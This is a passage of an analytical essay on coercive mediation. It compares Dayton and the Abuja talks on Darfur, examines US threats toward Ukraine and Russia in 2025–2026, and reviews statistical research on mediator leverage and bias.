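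The theory does not show that the compromise was fair. The Contact Group had drawn up the 51–49 division when the Serbs held about 70% of Bosnia, and the Americans kept it after the Serbs had lost much of that land. Christopher had negotiated the plan and did not want to reopen it. Clark said in 2025 that a stronger agreement would have been possible if the Croats and Bosniaks had taken Banja Luka. He may be right, but the Bosniaks could hardly have taken the city alone, and Tudjman had reasons to stop. His army had just suffered losses crossing the Una river, and he needed Milosevic's cooperation to recover Eastern Slavonia, a part of Croatia that rebel Serbs still held.

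### Force and attacks on civilians

According to the theory of muscular mediation, forceful mediation is also likely to increase violence against civilians when the mediator's terms threaten a vital interest of one side, that side is able to attack its opponent's civilians, and the mediator has not sent enough troops to stop it. Before a mediator uses force, the stronger side may spare civilians because it fears punishment. Once punishment begins, it has less to lose by attacking them, and it may hurry to seize land or drive people out while it still can.

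On this view, growing Western support for the Bosniaks and Croats contributed to the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. Bosnian Serb forces overran the town, which the United Nations had declared a "safe area" but could not defend, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. They had long wanted the eastern enclaves, and the military balance was turning against them. That shift may help explain the timing of the attack, but the explanation depends on inferences about what Serb leaders were thinking. Earlier and heavier air strikes might have deterred them, in which case the mistake was using too little force.

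In 1999, the United States threatened to bomb Yugoslavia unless it let Kosovo hold a referendum on independence, but had no troops there to protect the province's ethnic Albanian majority. Yugoslavia refused. After NATO began bombing, Yugoslav forces killed about 10,000 Albanians and drove about 850,000 out of Kosovo within weeks.

The danger was smaller after Dayton because each side kept what mattered most to it and few vulnerable enclaves remained after three years of expulsions. In addition, 60,000 peacekeepers arrived to enforce the agreement, while Darfur had no comparable force.

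### The deadlines at Abuja

Rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, took up arms in 2003 because the government had neglected and excluded the region. The government and its allied militia, the Janjaweed, responded by destroying villages on a vast scale. By 2006, the war had killed an estimated 350,000 people and displaced almost two million, according to *No Ownership, No Peace* (Nathan, 2006).

In November 2005 the African Union opened a seventh round of peace talks in Abuja, Nigeria, between Sudan's government and three rebel groups. Minni Minawi led the militarily stronger faction of the Sudan Liberation Movement. Minawi's fighters came mainly from the Zaghawa, who made up about 8% of Darfur's people. Abdel Wahid al-Nur led the other faction, and his supporters were mainly Fur, who made up between a quarter and a third of the population. The third group, the Justice and Equality Movement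 (JEM), was a small Islamist group with ambitions beyond Darfur.

The UN Security Council had set a deadline of December 31. When it passed, UN and African Union officials named dates in February, and then the African Union settled on April 30. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, warned the parties that donors' patience was "not unlimited". Other officials threatened sanctions or said money for the talks might run out. The parties ignored the early deadlines because nothing happened when they passed.

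On April 25 the mediators presented an 86-page agreement in English and gave the parties five days to take it or leave it. An Arabic version, with significant mistranslations, was not ready until April 28. The rebels asked for three weeks to study the text, and the mediators refused. On April 30 the government accepted the draft and the rebels rejected it, as PBS News Hour (2006) reported.

The African Union then extended the deadline twice, by 48 hours each time. President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, US Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick and the British minister Hilary Benn led the final effort. They offered the rebels amendments and guarantees but also threatened sanctions against both individual rebels and their groups. President George W. Bush sent Minawi a letter promising strong American support for carrying out the agreement, according to the Sun Journal.

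Officials put the most pressure on Minawi because he had the largest fighting force. On the last evening, he announced that he opposed the agreement, after privately promising Zoellick his support. Zoellick told him, "I can be a very good friend, but I am a fearsome enemy," according to OODA Loop (2006). Minawi had also heard that refusing might put his name on the Security Council's sanctions list. He signed on May 5, a few hours after learning that his brother had been killed in the fighting. The next day he said, according to the London Review of Books (2006), "I calculated the balance of forces and I knew I had to sign."

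Abdel Wahid and JEM refused to sign. They wanted more political posts, a role in disarming the militias and better compensation for victims, according to PBS News Hour's *Deadline Passes in Darfur Without All Rebels Signing Peace Deal* (2006). The African Union gave them until May 15, then extended the deadline. "The deadline does not concern me," Abdel Wahid told Asharq Al-Awsat. But once Minawi and the government had signed, the mediators' foreign backers refused to change the text, even to meet Abdel Wahid's fairly modest demands.

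The rebels as a whole were much weaker than the government, but the officials did not press the weakest rebel leader hardest. Government troops, the Janjaweed and Minawi's fighters were all attacking Abdel Wahid's people, and Nathan thinks Abdel Wahid was the only leader who keenly wanted a settlement. But he may have thought the agreement protected his people too little to be worth signing. Alex de Waal, who advised the mediators, says many rebels also hoped for a foreign military intervention, which would have given them a reason to wait.

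The New Republic's *Why Abuja Won't Save Darfur* (2006) argues that Minawi's faction signed under "genocidal duress", because the alternative was more killing. *Darfur talks* (De Waal 2006) had warned on May 4 that the Sudanese government would probably launch a large offensive if the talks failed. De Waal was predicting what that government would do, whereas Zoellick and the other officials were threatening penalties that their own governments could help impose. Those officials' governments had done little to make the Sudanese government fear the consequences of another offensive.

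The violence continued. Minawi and the government allied militarily and attacked communities that supported Abdel Wahid, and by September the government had begun a major offensive. Two of the three conditions in the theory of muscular mediation were present, since the government could attack civilians and the African Union had too few peacekeepers to stop it. The third condition fits poorly, because the government had readily accepted the draft. The agreement instead increased the danger by giving the government a new ally against the rebels who had refused to sign.

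### Nathan's critique and the replies

Nathan calls the approach at Abuja "deadline diplomacy" and argues that it harmed the mediators more than it influenced the parties. Donors paid for the talks in arrears and kept threatening to stop, so the mediators could never plan more than a few weeks ahead. They had no time to train inexperienced rebel negotiators properly or to consult people in Darfur. To save time, they wrote proposals that were far ahead of anything the parties had discussed, and the parties then lobbied the mediators instead of bargaining with each other.

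His main argument is that leaders have to defend a peace agreement's compromises to their own followers, and they can hardly do this if somebody else made the compromises for them. Two days after the signing, six of the mediators published an open letter to the rebels who had refused. It attributed many of their suspicions to misunderstanding and to a lack of time to study the text. Nathan regards this as an indictment of the haste, since the mediators had by then closed the agreement to changes. (He had left the mediation team in mid-March, so for the final weeks he depends on colleagues, press reports and published statements.)

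The African Union told its critics that the rebels had not won the war and so could not impose their terms. The rebels' failure to win limited what they could get, but it did not determine what the mediators wrote or require a deadline of only five days.

In African Arguments' *War in Darfur and the Search for Peace*, de Waal agreed that the deadlines were arbitrary but gave three reasons for hurrying. Neighboring Chad was sliding into a war in which JEM would fight for the Chadian government, which did not want Darfur settled. The Sudanese vice president most willing to compromise was losing influence in his own government. And the United States wanted a quick agreement so that UN peacekeepers could enter Darfur. The first two reasons are strong because the chance of peace was shrinking. The third mainly reflected Washington's priorities, and de Waal criticizes American activists for encouraging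 it.

Even so, he believed a little more time could have closed the gap. He stayed in Abuja for two weeks after the signing to work with Abdel Wahid and came close to an agreement. A few days before the signing, he had told reporters the draft was the best the rebels would ever get. A later article, African Arguments' *Darfur*, accepts the criticism that the parties had no ownership of the agreement. It adds that both sides spent their effort performing for foreign governments, because the more important negotiation, over peacekeepers, was between Khartoum and Washington.

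Nathan acknowledges that the parties barely negotiated, that more patient talks might have dragged on without result, and that the parties were responsible for the failure. He also thinks that empty threats made matters worse by emboldening the parties. He therefore objects to the pressure partly because it was badly timed and partly because nobody backed it up.

### Why the Dayton deadline succeeded

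The presidents at Dayton had three weeks, but the Americans had spent the previous months shuttling between them. By November the parties had accepted basic principles and a ceasefire, and at Dayton they bargained over much of the map themselves. The FAMA Collection's *21 Days @ Wright-Patterson Air Force Base* points out that much work has to come before locking leaders up until they agree, which is what "Dayton" later came to mean. At Abuja, the mediators had almost no agreements to build on when they presented their text.

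Military force also affected the two negotiations. NATO and the Croatian army had reduced what the Bosnian Serbs could expect to gain from more fighting, and NATO was ready to send many troops to protect the settlement. In Darfur, the government had suffered no comparable setback and regarded the rebels as too weak to deserve large concessions. Abdel Wahid had little reason to believe that anyone would protect his people if he signed.

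The contrast in signatures is partly misleading because the Bosnian Serb leaders did not have to consent at Dayton. Milosevic conceded Sarajevo for them, and they would almost certainly have refused if given the choice. In Darfur, nobody could sign for Abdel Wahid or JEM. If Darfur's rebels had depended on a single foreign patron who wanted peace, the mediators might have obtained all the signatures, but the agreement would have been no more acceptable to the people it covered.

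The mediators also responded differently when one party refused to sign while others were willing. Christopher would not let Serbia and Croatia sign without Izetbegovic, so Milosevic had to offer more on Brcko to get Izetbegovic's agreement. At Abuja, the officials let the government and Minawi sign without the others. After that, the government did not need to make Abdel Wahid a better offer, and Zoellick was already suggesting that the peace process could bypass him.

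## Withholding arms and intelligence: the United States and Ukraine since 2025

At Dayton, Warren Christopher warned the Bosnian government that it would lose American support if it blocked a settlement. President Trump was trying to mediate an end to Russia's war against Ukraine while his government supplied Ukraine with weapons and intelligence about Russian forces. In March 2025 the United States withdrew this support and only then negotiated over its return.

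Israel depended on the United States when American presidents pressed it, but it was the stronger side in its conflict. Ukraine also depended on the United States but was probably the weaker side, since Russia occupied about a fifth of its territory and had a much larger population to draw on. Ukraine's weakness, its dependence or both could therefore explain American pressure on it. Russia had reason to accept Ukraine's chief supplier as a mediator, because few others could do as much to change Ukraine's position. Sadat had reasoned the same way about the United States and Israel, although he led the weaker side.

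### The suspension of March 2025

On February 28, 2025, Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarreled in front of cameras in the Oval Office, and Zelensky left without signing a planned agreement on Ukraine's minerals. Trump suspended military aid on March 3. Two days later his officials confirmed that they had stopped sharing intelligence too, according to *Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025). A senior official said the initial plan was to withhold both for a week or two to pressure Zelensky, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025) reported.

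Officials gave different accounts of what Ukraine had to do. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, wanted progress toward negotiations and some "confidence building measures". Keith Kellogg, Trump's special envoy for Ukraine and Russia, called the suspension a "forcing function" in a talk on March 6 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He wanted a signed document before anything moved forward, but would not promise that signing the minerals agreement would restore intelligence sharing, because that was up to Trump. The Cipher Brief reported that he also said the Ukrainians had "brought it on themselves", which suggests that the suspension was partly a punishment for the quarrel in the Oval Office. When the conditions are this vague, a party may concede more than the mediator needs, or it may doubt that any concession will end the penalty.

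The two governments settled the matter in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on March 11. According to the President of Ukraine's *Joint Statement of Ukrainian and American delegations following their meeting in Jeddah* (2025), Ukraine was ready to accept an immediate 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same, and the United States would restore intelligence sharing at once and resume military aid. This was a real concession by Ukraine, which had wanted security guarantees before it stopped fighting and received none in the statement. But Ukraine gave up no territory, and the ceasefire now depended on Russia's acceptance.

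In the statement, the United States promised to tell Russia that Russian reciprocity was "the key to achieving peace", but it named no penalty if Russia refused. On March 18 President Vladimir Putin declined the full ceasefire and agreed only to a 30-day halt in attacks on energy facilities. The Kremlin also demanded that foreign countries stop giving Ukraine any arms or intelligence, both of which the United States had just shown it was willing to withhold.

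Withholding military support affects both sides of a war. Just Security argued that Moscow would see any pause in intelligence sharing as reduced pressure on Russia, and that the United States might receive less intelligence from Ukraine in return. In the earlier example of two sides dividing 100 points, the threat to cut off food aid lowered B's walk-away value from 15 to 5 and left A's at 60. Suppose a cut in arms also helps A in the war and raises its walk-away value to 65. The best terms for a mediator who wants agreement are then 80 to 20, which gives A everything it demanded. Compared with the threat to food aid, B loses another 2.5 points and the chance of agreement falls slightly, to 37.5%, so the mediator gains nothing.

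### Threats and sanctions against Russia

Russia's demands in early 2025 went well beyond a ceasefire. According to the Daily Herald, Russia wanted Ukraine to abandon its bid to join NATO and withdraw from four regions that Russia had annexed but did not fully control. It also wanted NATO to remove forces deployed to former Warsaw Pact countries since 1997.

On March 7, four days after suspending aid to Ukraine, Trump said he was "strongly considering" sanctions and tariffs on Russia until there was a ceasefire and a final settlement. The Japan Times (2025) noted a report from earlier that week that the White House was preparing possible sanctions relief for Russia. Hours after the threat, Trump told reporters that he was finding Ukraine more difficult to deal with and that he trusted Putin. The BBC's *Trump 'strongly considering' large-scale sanctions and tariffs on Russia* suggested that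 he might be trying to look more even-handed. It said the tariff threat probably would not bother Putin much compared with what he was gaining from the rift between the United States and Europe.

Trump did not carry out this threat when Putin turned down the ceasefire. In July he threatened tariffs of about 100% on Russia's trading partners unless there was a deal within 50 days, and later brought the deadline forward to August 8. India was the only major buyer of Russian oil he penalized, with an extra 25% tariff. A week after the deadline he met Putin in Alaska, and then stopped insisting on a ceasefire before peace talks.

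On October 22, 2025, the US Treasury imposed a much heavier penalty on Russia by sanctioning Rosneft and Lukoil, the oil companies responsible for about half of its crude exports. Foreign banks that dealt with them also risked sanctions, which threatened the companies' sales to India and China. Russia had refused the American ceasefire proposal for seven months before it faced a penalty comparable to the suspension of military aid to Ukraine, which had accepted the proposal after eight days without that aid.

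### The 28-point plan

A month later, in November 2025, the administration was pressing Ukraine again. A 28-point peace plan that Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had worked on after talks with a Russian envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, became public. Under the plan, Ukraine would withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held, limit its army to 600,000 and write into its constitution that it would not join NATO. Russia would stop along the front line in two other regions and leave some smaller areas. It would also get gradual sanctions relief and an invitation to rejoin the G8. The plan included security guarantees for Ukraine but few details about them.

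Trump gave Ukraine until Thanksgiving, November 27, to accept the plan. Reuters reported that American officials had also threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons. Zelensky told Ukrainians that they might have to choose between losing their dignity and losing a key partner, but he asked to work on the plan's text rather than rejecting it.

American, Ukrainian and European officials met in Geneva on November 23. The United States could not easily leave the Europeans out, because the plan promised things that only they could deliver. Most of Russia's frozen reserves were in Belgium, for example, and the European Union had imposed its own sanctions. Trump dropped the deadline two days before it expired. In late December Zelensky presented a 20-point draft that allowed Ukraine a peacetime army of 800,000 and no longer required it to renounce NATO membership, but the future of Donetsk was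 still unsettled.

Like Izetbegovic at Dayton, Zelensky got better terms by holding out against a deadline. But Milosevic had agreed to Izetbegovic's improved terms, whereas Russia had not agreed to Zelensky's. On December 2 Putin met Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, for about five hours without reaching a compromise. The revisions had moved the American position closer to Ukraine's without narrowing the gap between Ukraine and Russia.

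### Refineries, diesel and satellites

Talks among the United States, Ukraine and Russia in Abu Dhabi and Geneva in early 2026 produced no settlement. Ukraine and Russia agreed to a three-day truce in May, during which each accused the other of violations.

By autumn the main quarrel between Washington and Kyiv was over Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the attacks for the high energy prices that were hurting Republicans before the November midterm elections. Experts mainly blamed the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report. In Miami on October 9, Witkoff and Kushner told Ukrainian officials that the United States was frustrated with the strikes. They also defended a new deal that let Russia sell diesel to the United States and other countries.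 The White House hoped the deal would soften Russia's stance on peace talks, but Russia had made no concession in return.

American officials then threatened to stop sharing intelligence and to suspend the mechanism through which Ukraine obtains American weapons, according to Ynet's *Trump administration threatens Ukraine arms cutoff over Russian oil strikes* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Trump called on Ukraine to find a new president. On October 11 he announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an "energy ceasefire". Neither country confirmed it, and Russia hit power plants in Kyiv and Kharkiv that night.

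It is harder to tell which of the October threats took effect. The New Voice of Ukraine's *No sign U.S. is cutting off weapons or intelligence to Ukraine* (2026), citing Politico, reported that supplies seemed to be continuing. Talcott's *Trump mulls intelligence-sharing with Ukraine* (2026) reported that Zelensky said Kyiv had received no intelligence from its partners about one Russian missile attack. Trump said on October 14 that the United States was still sharing intelligence.

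That same week, however, Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink that Ukrainian drones relied on, stopped working on fast-moving objects. This hampered strikes in occupied territory and slowed the drones that intercept Russian ones. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else there did. By October 15 the service worked again at speeds of up to 160 kilometers per hour. In November Ukraine said that speed restrictions were again hampering its air defense, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Musk's Starshield defense limited again, enabling Russian strikes* (2026). The administration seems not to have carried out the cutoff it threatened, but Ukraine lost part of a service that the reported threats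 had not mentioned.

The US pressure on Ukraine to stop striking Russian refineries is hard to explain as an attempt to get an agreement. In the worked example, lowering A's walk-away value makes agreement more likely and gives B better terms. Ukraine's strikes lowered Russia's walk-away value if they made a longer war more expensive for Russia. A mediator might still want to stop the strikes for fear that Russia would leave the talks, but the administration's worry about fuel prices explains the pressure better.

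### The January deadline

Talks in Abu Dhabi on November 10 and 11 ended without a breakthrough but with a promise to invite the Europeans to later rounds (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). A few days later, Kushner said the United States was also arranging direct contacts between Europe and Russia (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. facilitating direct engagement between Europe and Russia amid push for peace*).

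The administration then began urging Kyiv to reach a deal by January, fearing that the new Congress would increase support for Ukraine, according to media reports cited in UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026). The envoys also warned Moscow that a tougher Congress could send Ukraine more aid and put more pressure on Russia, according to *Trump Envoys Tell Moscow Time Is Running Out for Ukraine Peace Deal*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

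If the forecasts about Congress are right, the January deadline should worry Russia, while Ukraine has a reason to wait. Urging Ukraine to settle by then means asking it to give up an expected improvement in its position. (Ukraine may doubt that Congress can help much, since Trump will still control intelligence and Starshield.)

According to Vivdych's *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow* (2026), the Americans and Europeans were preparing "concepts" in early December that Kushner hoped to share with Russia very soon. On December 4 the envoys met Ukrainian, European and NATO officials online to agree on a position. Nobody had set a date for the next round with Russia, which Britain and France accused of "blatant stalling tactics".

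### How other suppliers weaken the threat

Ukraine could do little to replace American support in March 2025. Britain promised to keep helping, but the prime minister's spokesman would not confirm whether it was still passing on American intelligence. Ukraine had some intelligence capacity of its own, including at least three secret bases that the CIA had helped it build to intercept Russian communications.

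European money became more important over the following months. In July 2025 Trump agreed that European allies would pay for American weapons for Ukraine. In December EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years.

Other suppliers make a mediator's threat less effective even if they can replace only part of the mediator's aid. Suppose that 10 of B's 15 points come from that aid, and that another supplier would replace 6 of them after a cutoff. The threat then lowers B's walk-away value to 11 instead of 5. Under the best terms for agreement, B gets 25.5 points instead of 22.5, and the chance of agreement is 31% instead of 38%. B still gets less than the 27.5 points it would get without the threat.

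Money is only a partial substitute, however, because some of what Ukraine needs comes only from the United States. The October 2026 threat also covered the American weapons that Europeans buy for Ukraine, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). European factories can supply shells and drones, but they cannot quickly replace Patriot interceptors or American warnings of missile launches. Still, European purchases give the United States more reason not to carry out the threat, because blocking sales loses revenue and offends the allies who are paying, whereas ending donations saves money.

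American officials also tried to enlist Ukraine's other supporters in pressing it to stop the refinery strikes. "They're calling Kyiv, they're calling everyone in Europe," one European official told the Financial Times. If European governments had made their own aid depend on the same condition, Ukraine would have lost much of the protection that a second supplier provides.

European aid could prolong the war, because a party with better prospects is harder to satisfy. In the model, raising B's walk-away value makes agreement less likely. But Russia refused a ceasefire in March 2025, just after the United States had shown that it might abandon Ukraine. This is only one case, but it gives little reason to think that a weaker Ukraine would have led Russia to accept less than its full demands.

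### Whether the pressure fell on both sides

Kellogg said in March 2025 that the administration was applying "sticks and carrots, on both sides". Several of the main threats and penalties have indeed been against Russia.

| Date | Target | Threat or penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ukraine | Suspension of military aid and intelligence | Lasted about a week |
| March 2025 | Russia | Banking sanctions and tariffs | No action after Russia refused the ceasefire |
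| July 2025 | Russia | Tariffs on its trading partners | Extra tariff on India |
| October 2025 | Russia | Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil | Took effect |
| November 2025 | Ukraine | Loss of weapons and intelligence over the 28-point plan | Trump dropped the deadline |
| October 2026 | Ukraine | Loss of weapons and intelligence over refinery strikes | No sign of a general cutoff |
| October 2026 | Ukraine | Limits on Starshield | Took effect, then partly eased |

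Kellogg's claim described March 2025 poorly. As examples of pressure on Russia, he cited sanctions on named oil tankers, but the Biden administration had imposed most of these. He also cited tougher energy sanctions, which Trump did not impose until October, and mentioned seizing frozen Russian assets to rebuild and rearm Ukraine. The 28-point plan would have put $100 billion of those assets into American-led reconstruction and given the United States half of the profits.

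The administration had a better argument for wanting a quick settlement. Kellogg said that the war was killing about 600 soldiers a day and that nobody should get into a war of attrition with Russia. If Ukraine's position was going to weaken as the war went on, a poor settlement in 2025 could have been better for it than a worse one later. This justifies pressing for a ceasefire along the front line, which Ukraine accepted, but it is a weaker justification for asking Ukraine to give up land that Russia had failed to take. In June 2026 Kellogg, by then out of office, opposed forcing Ukraine to give up that land, according to the Washington Examiner's *Keith Kellogg* (2026).

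Defenders of the administration can also point out that it had fewer ways to pressure Russia, which did not rely on American supplies, so threats against Ukraine were easier to make. But the United States could have pressured Russia by sending Ukraine more weapons, as its envoys recognized when they warned Moscow about the next Congress.

Critics who said that all the pressure fell on Ukraine were nearly right in March 2025 and wrong by October, when the oil sanctions hit one of Russia's main sources of income. The administration also seems not to have carried out its broadest later threats against Ukraine, which has not agreed to give up Donetsk. The critics are on firmer ground about timing and speed. The United States penalized Ukraine before putting the ceasefire proposal to it, and penalized Russia only after months of refusals. A cut in intelligence or satellite service can also cost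 lives within days, while oil sanctions reduce a government's income over months. (The BBC said it was unclear whether the March suspension had enabled a large Russian attack on Ukraine's energy system that week.)

Doubts about Russia's intentions have since spread to the administration. Fenbert cites a Wall Street Journal report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said Russia is not serious about the negotiations. If he is right, further Ukrainian concessions would probably not have ended the war, and Russia could have treated them as the starting point for its next demands, as Sadat feared Israel would do in 1978.

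## What the statistical studies show

Political scientists have compared hundreds of disputes to try to learn how often a mediator's pressure works and which side usually receives it, since well-known cases alone cannot show this. The studies mostly find that mediators with leverage get more agreements, and there is some evidence that biased mediators get different terms from unbiased ones. Neither result shows that pressure falls on the weaker side.

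### Leverage and signatures

Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared styles of mediation in international crises between 1918 and 2001, using data from the International Crisis Behavior project. They distinguished facilitation, formulation and manipulation, which roughly match Zartman and Touval's three roles. Manipulation did the most to make a formal agreement likely and contributed the most to ending the crisis.

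"Manipulation" is a broad category in this research. *Politics by means other than war* (Beardsley 2006), a doctoral dissertation that uses the same project's data, codes a mediator as manipulative if it used coercion, quarantine or intervention, sent observers, or gave military, political, economic or humanitarian aid. A mediator that threatened an invasion therefore gets the same code as one that paid for food. The finding that manipulation produces agreements may be due as much to the rewards as to the threats.

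Of the 436 crises in the dissertation, 131 had a mediator. By this measure, mediators used manipulation in 44 of those 131, or about a third. A second dataset, SHERFACS, which divides disputes into phases, gave almost the same share, 72 of 207.

The mediator's identity was the best predictor of manipulation. With other factors held at their medians, great powers were 29 percentage points more likely than other mediators to use it. This makes the effect of pressure hard to separate from the effect of a great power's involvement, since its interest alone may influence the parties. Beardsley warns about this problem and notes that the 2006 article checked for it.

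Research on civil wars also links leverage to agreement. In *Committing to Bargain*, Danneman studied civil wars between 1945 and 1999 in which states mediated, and found that the parties were more likely to start talks and strike bargains when the mediator was able and willing to enforce their understandings. *Leanings and Dealings* covers mediation by international organizations in civil wars from 1975 to 2004, and finds that organizations with significant trade leverage succeeded more often.

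Reid (2017), in *Finding a Peace that Lasts*, distinguishes capability leverage, which comes from a mediator's wealth and power, from credibility leverage, which comes from historical and cultural ties that help the mediator understand the conflict. In civil war mediation between 1989 and 2006, capability leverage made short-term success more likely. This does not show that threats produced this success, because capability is only what a mediator could use, and a rich government that never threatened anyone would still have plenty of it.

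Agreements reached with credibility leverage lasted more than twice as long as those without it, according to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*. Beardsley, Quinn and their coauthors found that facilitation did the most to achieve a lasting reduction in tension. Researchers still disagree about how much pressure weakens a settlement. In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepts a reanalysis by Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg in which lighter mediation helped stability less than he had first found.

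### Who mediates which disputes

In all these comparisons, mediators with leverage take on different disputes from mediators without it. Researchers call this problem selection, and it can make pressure look better or worse than it is.

Suppose there are 200 disputes: 100 easy ones, in which the parties are nearly ready to settle, and 100 hard ones, in which they are far apart. A mediator without leverage gets an agreement in 60% of the easy disputes and 20% of the hard ones. Leverage raises both rates by 10 percentage points, to 70% and 30%. Mediators with leverage handle 100 disputes and mediators without it handle the other 100, and only the mix of easy and hard disputes each group gets can vary.

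| Disputes handled by mediators with leverage | Their success rate | Success rate of the others | Apparent effect of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hard, 20 easy | 38% | 52% | −14 points |
| 20 hard, 80 easy | 62% | 28% | +34 points |

The true effect is 10 points in both rows. A researcher who compared only the overall success rates would conclude from the first row that leverage does harm, and from the second that it helps more than three times as much as it does. Comparing disputes of similar difficulty would give the right answer, but researchers can't directly observe how ready the parties were.

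The way parties choose mediators probably distorts the apparent effect of leverage in both directions. Beardsley's dissertation finds that parties prefer the most capable mediators when their bargaining problems are harder to manage, which would make leverage look less effective. *Intervention without leverage* suggests that parties choose weak mediators when they suspect stalling. This would make leverage look more effective, because those talks would often fail under any mediator but are counted as failures of weak ones.

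Beardsley studied low-level conflicts within states using competing-risks models, which treat the arrival of a weak mediator and the arrival of a strong one as separate events and estimate what makes each more likely. Weak mediators were more likely when fighting was causing heavy immediate damage, when leaders faced domestic pressure without democratic accountability, and when bargaining power was shifting. Under these conditions a side has reason to play for time, but the models do not measure whether any side intended to stall. The preferences of outside powers also mattered. Weak mediators were less common where foreigners had invested heavily and where neighboring states were strong.

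Researchers also disagree about whether mediation as a whole goes to easy or hard disputes. *Elusive Peacemakers*, a dissertation by Isak Svensson, finds that mediation in internal conflicts is more likely where a settlement is less likely. A government has more to lose by accepting a mediator than the mediator has by offering to help. Beardsley concludes that mediation tends to occur when the problems are manageable, or when a party has an ulterior reason to want it. He uses Camp David as an example. By September 1978 Egypt and Israel had learned from several wars, Sadat had already gone to Jerusalem, and neither leader wanted to alienate the United States. Carter's success was therefore less surprising than it looked, though Beardsley does not say that Carter made no difference.

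Part of the disagreement may arise because Beardsley studies mostly crises between states, whereas Svensson studies civil wars. Svensson's *Luxury of Choice*, a report on a later research project, found that the parties to civil wars accepted mediation only in the most costly conflicts, which was not true of disputes between states. A government that talks to rebels through a mediator gives them some recognition, so it has a reason to delay mediation that it would not have with another state. Findings about leverage in crises between states may therefore not apply to a war like Darfur's.

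Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the outsiders most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. The argument depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, which Beber supports with qualitative evidence. If the argument is right, studies of actual mediators leave out many of the third parties who would have done best.

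One statistical remedy is to estimate two equations together, one predicting which disputes get a mediator and the other predicting what happens in those that do. The method also allows for unmeasured factors that affect both. Beardsley found no sign of such factors in the choice of tactics in the crisis data, but he did find them in SHERFACS. When he applied selection models to mediation outcomes, he found that the type of mediator and the balance of power, which had seemed not to matter, had important effects. These results are reliable only if the equation for who gets a mediator is sound.

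Random assignment would remove the problem, but researchers can't randomly assign mediators to wars. Svensson and Karen Brounéus used random assignment on a small scale in Ethiopia, choosing participants for a dialogue program at random from among people who wanted to join.

### Bias and the terms of agreements

Svensson's work is the main statistical evidence on biased mediators in civil wars. He treats a mediator as biased if it has supported one side in the past. In his 2007 study of internal conflicts between 1989 and 2003, mediators biased toward the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements, according to his summary in *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013). Menninga's *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* reports that mediators biased toward the rebels had no effect on whether the parties signed.

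Svensson explains this through the government's fears. A settlement gives rebels recognition and a share of power, and the government worries that they will use both to take more. The rebels can ease that worry by accepting a mediator the government trusts.

The result fits two explanations equally well. Mediators may succeed by siding with the stronger party, which is usually the government. Or, in line with Touval's account, they may succeed because a government's friend can be the only outsider able to get it to concede. Data that record only whether the parties signed do not show whether the mediator pressed the rebels or its own ally.

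*Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson 2009) examines the terms of 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Mediators biased toward rebels produced agreements with political power sharing and third-party security guarantees more often than neutral mediators did. Mediators biased toward governments more often produced agreements with territorial power sharing and amnesties for the government's side.

The amnesties seem to benefit the side the mediator preferred, as do the power sharing and guarantees obtained by mediators who favored the rebels. Territorial power sharing is different, because it usually requires the government to give up some control over a region. Mediators who favored the government may have pressed it to make that concession. So bias seems to change the terms, but not always to the advantage of the side the mediator prefers.

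Svensson's account of neutral mediators is close to the accusation that mediators sacrifice the weaker side. He argues that a neutral mediator gets involved mainly to end the war, and so has a reason to hurry the parties into an agreement even if haste makes it worse. Such a mediator resembles the one in the worked example who cares only whether the two sides sign. Neutral mediators' agreements less often included power sharing, guarantees or the return of displaced civilians. These protections matter most to a side that will be exposed once it disarms, which in a civil war is usually the rebels.

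This evidence is suggestive, but Svensson also argues that parties look for biased mediators when they expect to make large concessions, because they want someone at the table who will protect them. If so, the expected concessions explain the choice of mediator, and a neutral mediator in the same talks might have produced the same clauses. Counting clauses also treats firm and vague promises alike, so the Camp David framework for the West Bank would count as a promise of self-government.

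According to Menninga, Burcu Savun (2008) distinguishes absolute bias, a mediator's closeness to one side regardless of its ties to the other, from relative bias, which compares the two relationships. A government that arms both sides has close ties to each but may have little relative bias. Savun argues that relative bias matters more for whether mediation succeeds.

Menninga extends the comparison to groups of mediators. Almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator, and her measure of balance combines their biases. Agreement was more likely when each side had a mediator who favored it, but only when the group was small. *Leanings and Dealings* reports a similar result for organizations. Those whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members had no interest in the conflict.

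Mediators with balanced ties can still put unequal pressure on the two sides. In the Gaza talks of October 2025, the United States had close ties to Israel, while Qatar and Turkey had close ties to Hamas. A measure based on these ties would probably classify the mediation as balanced, although Hamas faced far greater threats if it refused than Netanyahu did.

Past support is also a mild form of bias compared with fighting in the war. A report by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO 2025) on conflicts that draw in neighboring countries found that outside powers that were militarily involved while claiming to mediate lacked credibility and put their own interests first. Svensson's results are not a reason to trust such mediators.

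### The missing measure of who was pressed

The datasets behind these studies record whether the mediator used leverage, how powerful the mediator was, or whom it had supported before. None appears to record which side the mediator pressed, and the other measures don't show this.

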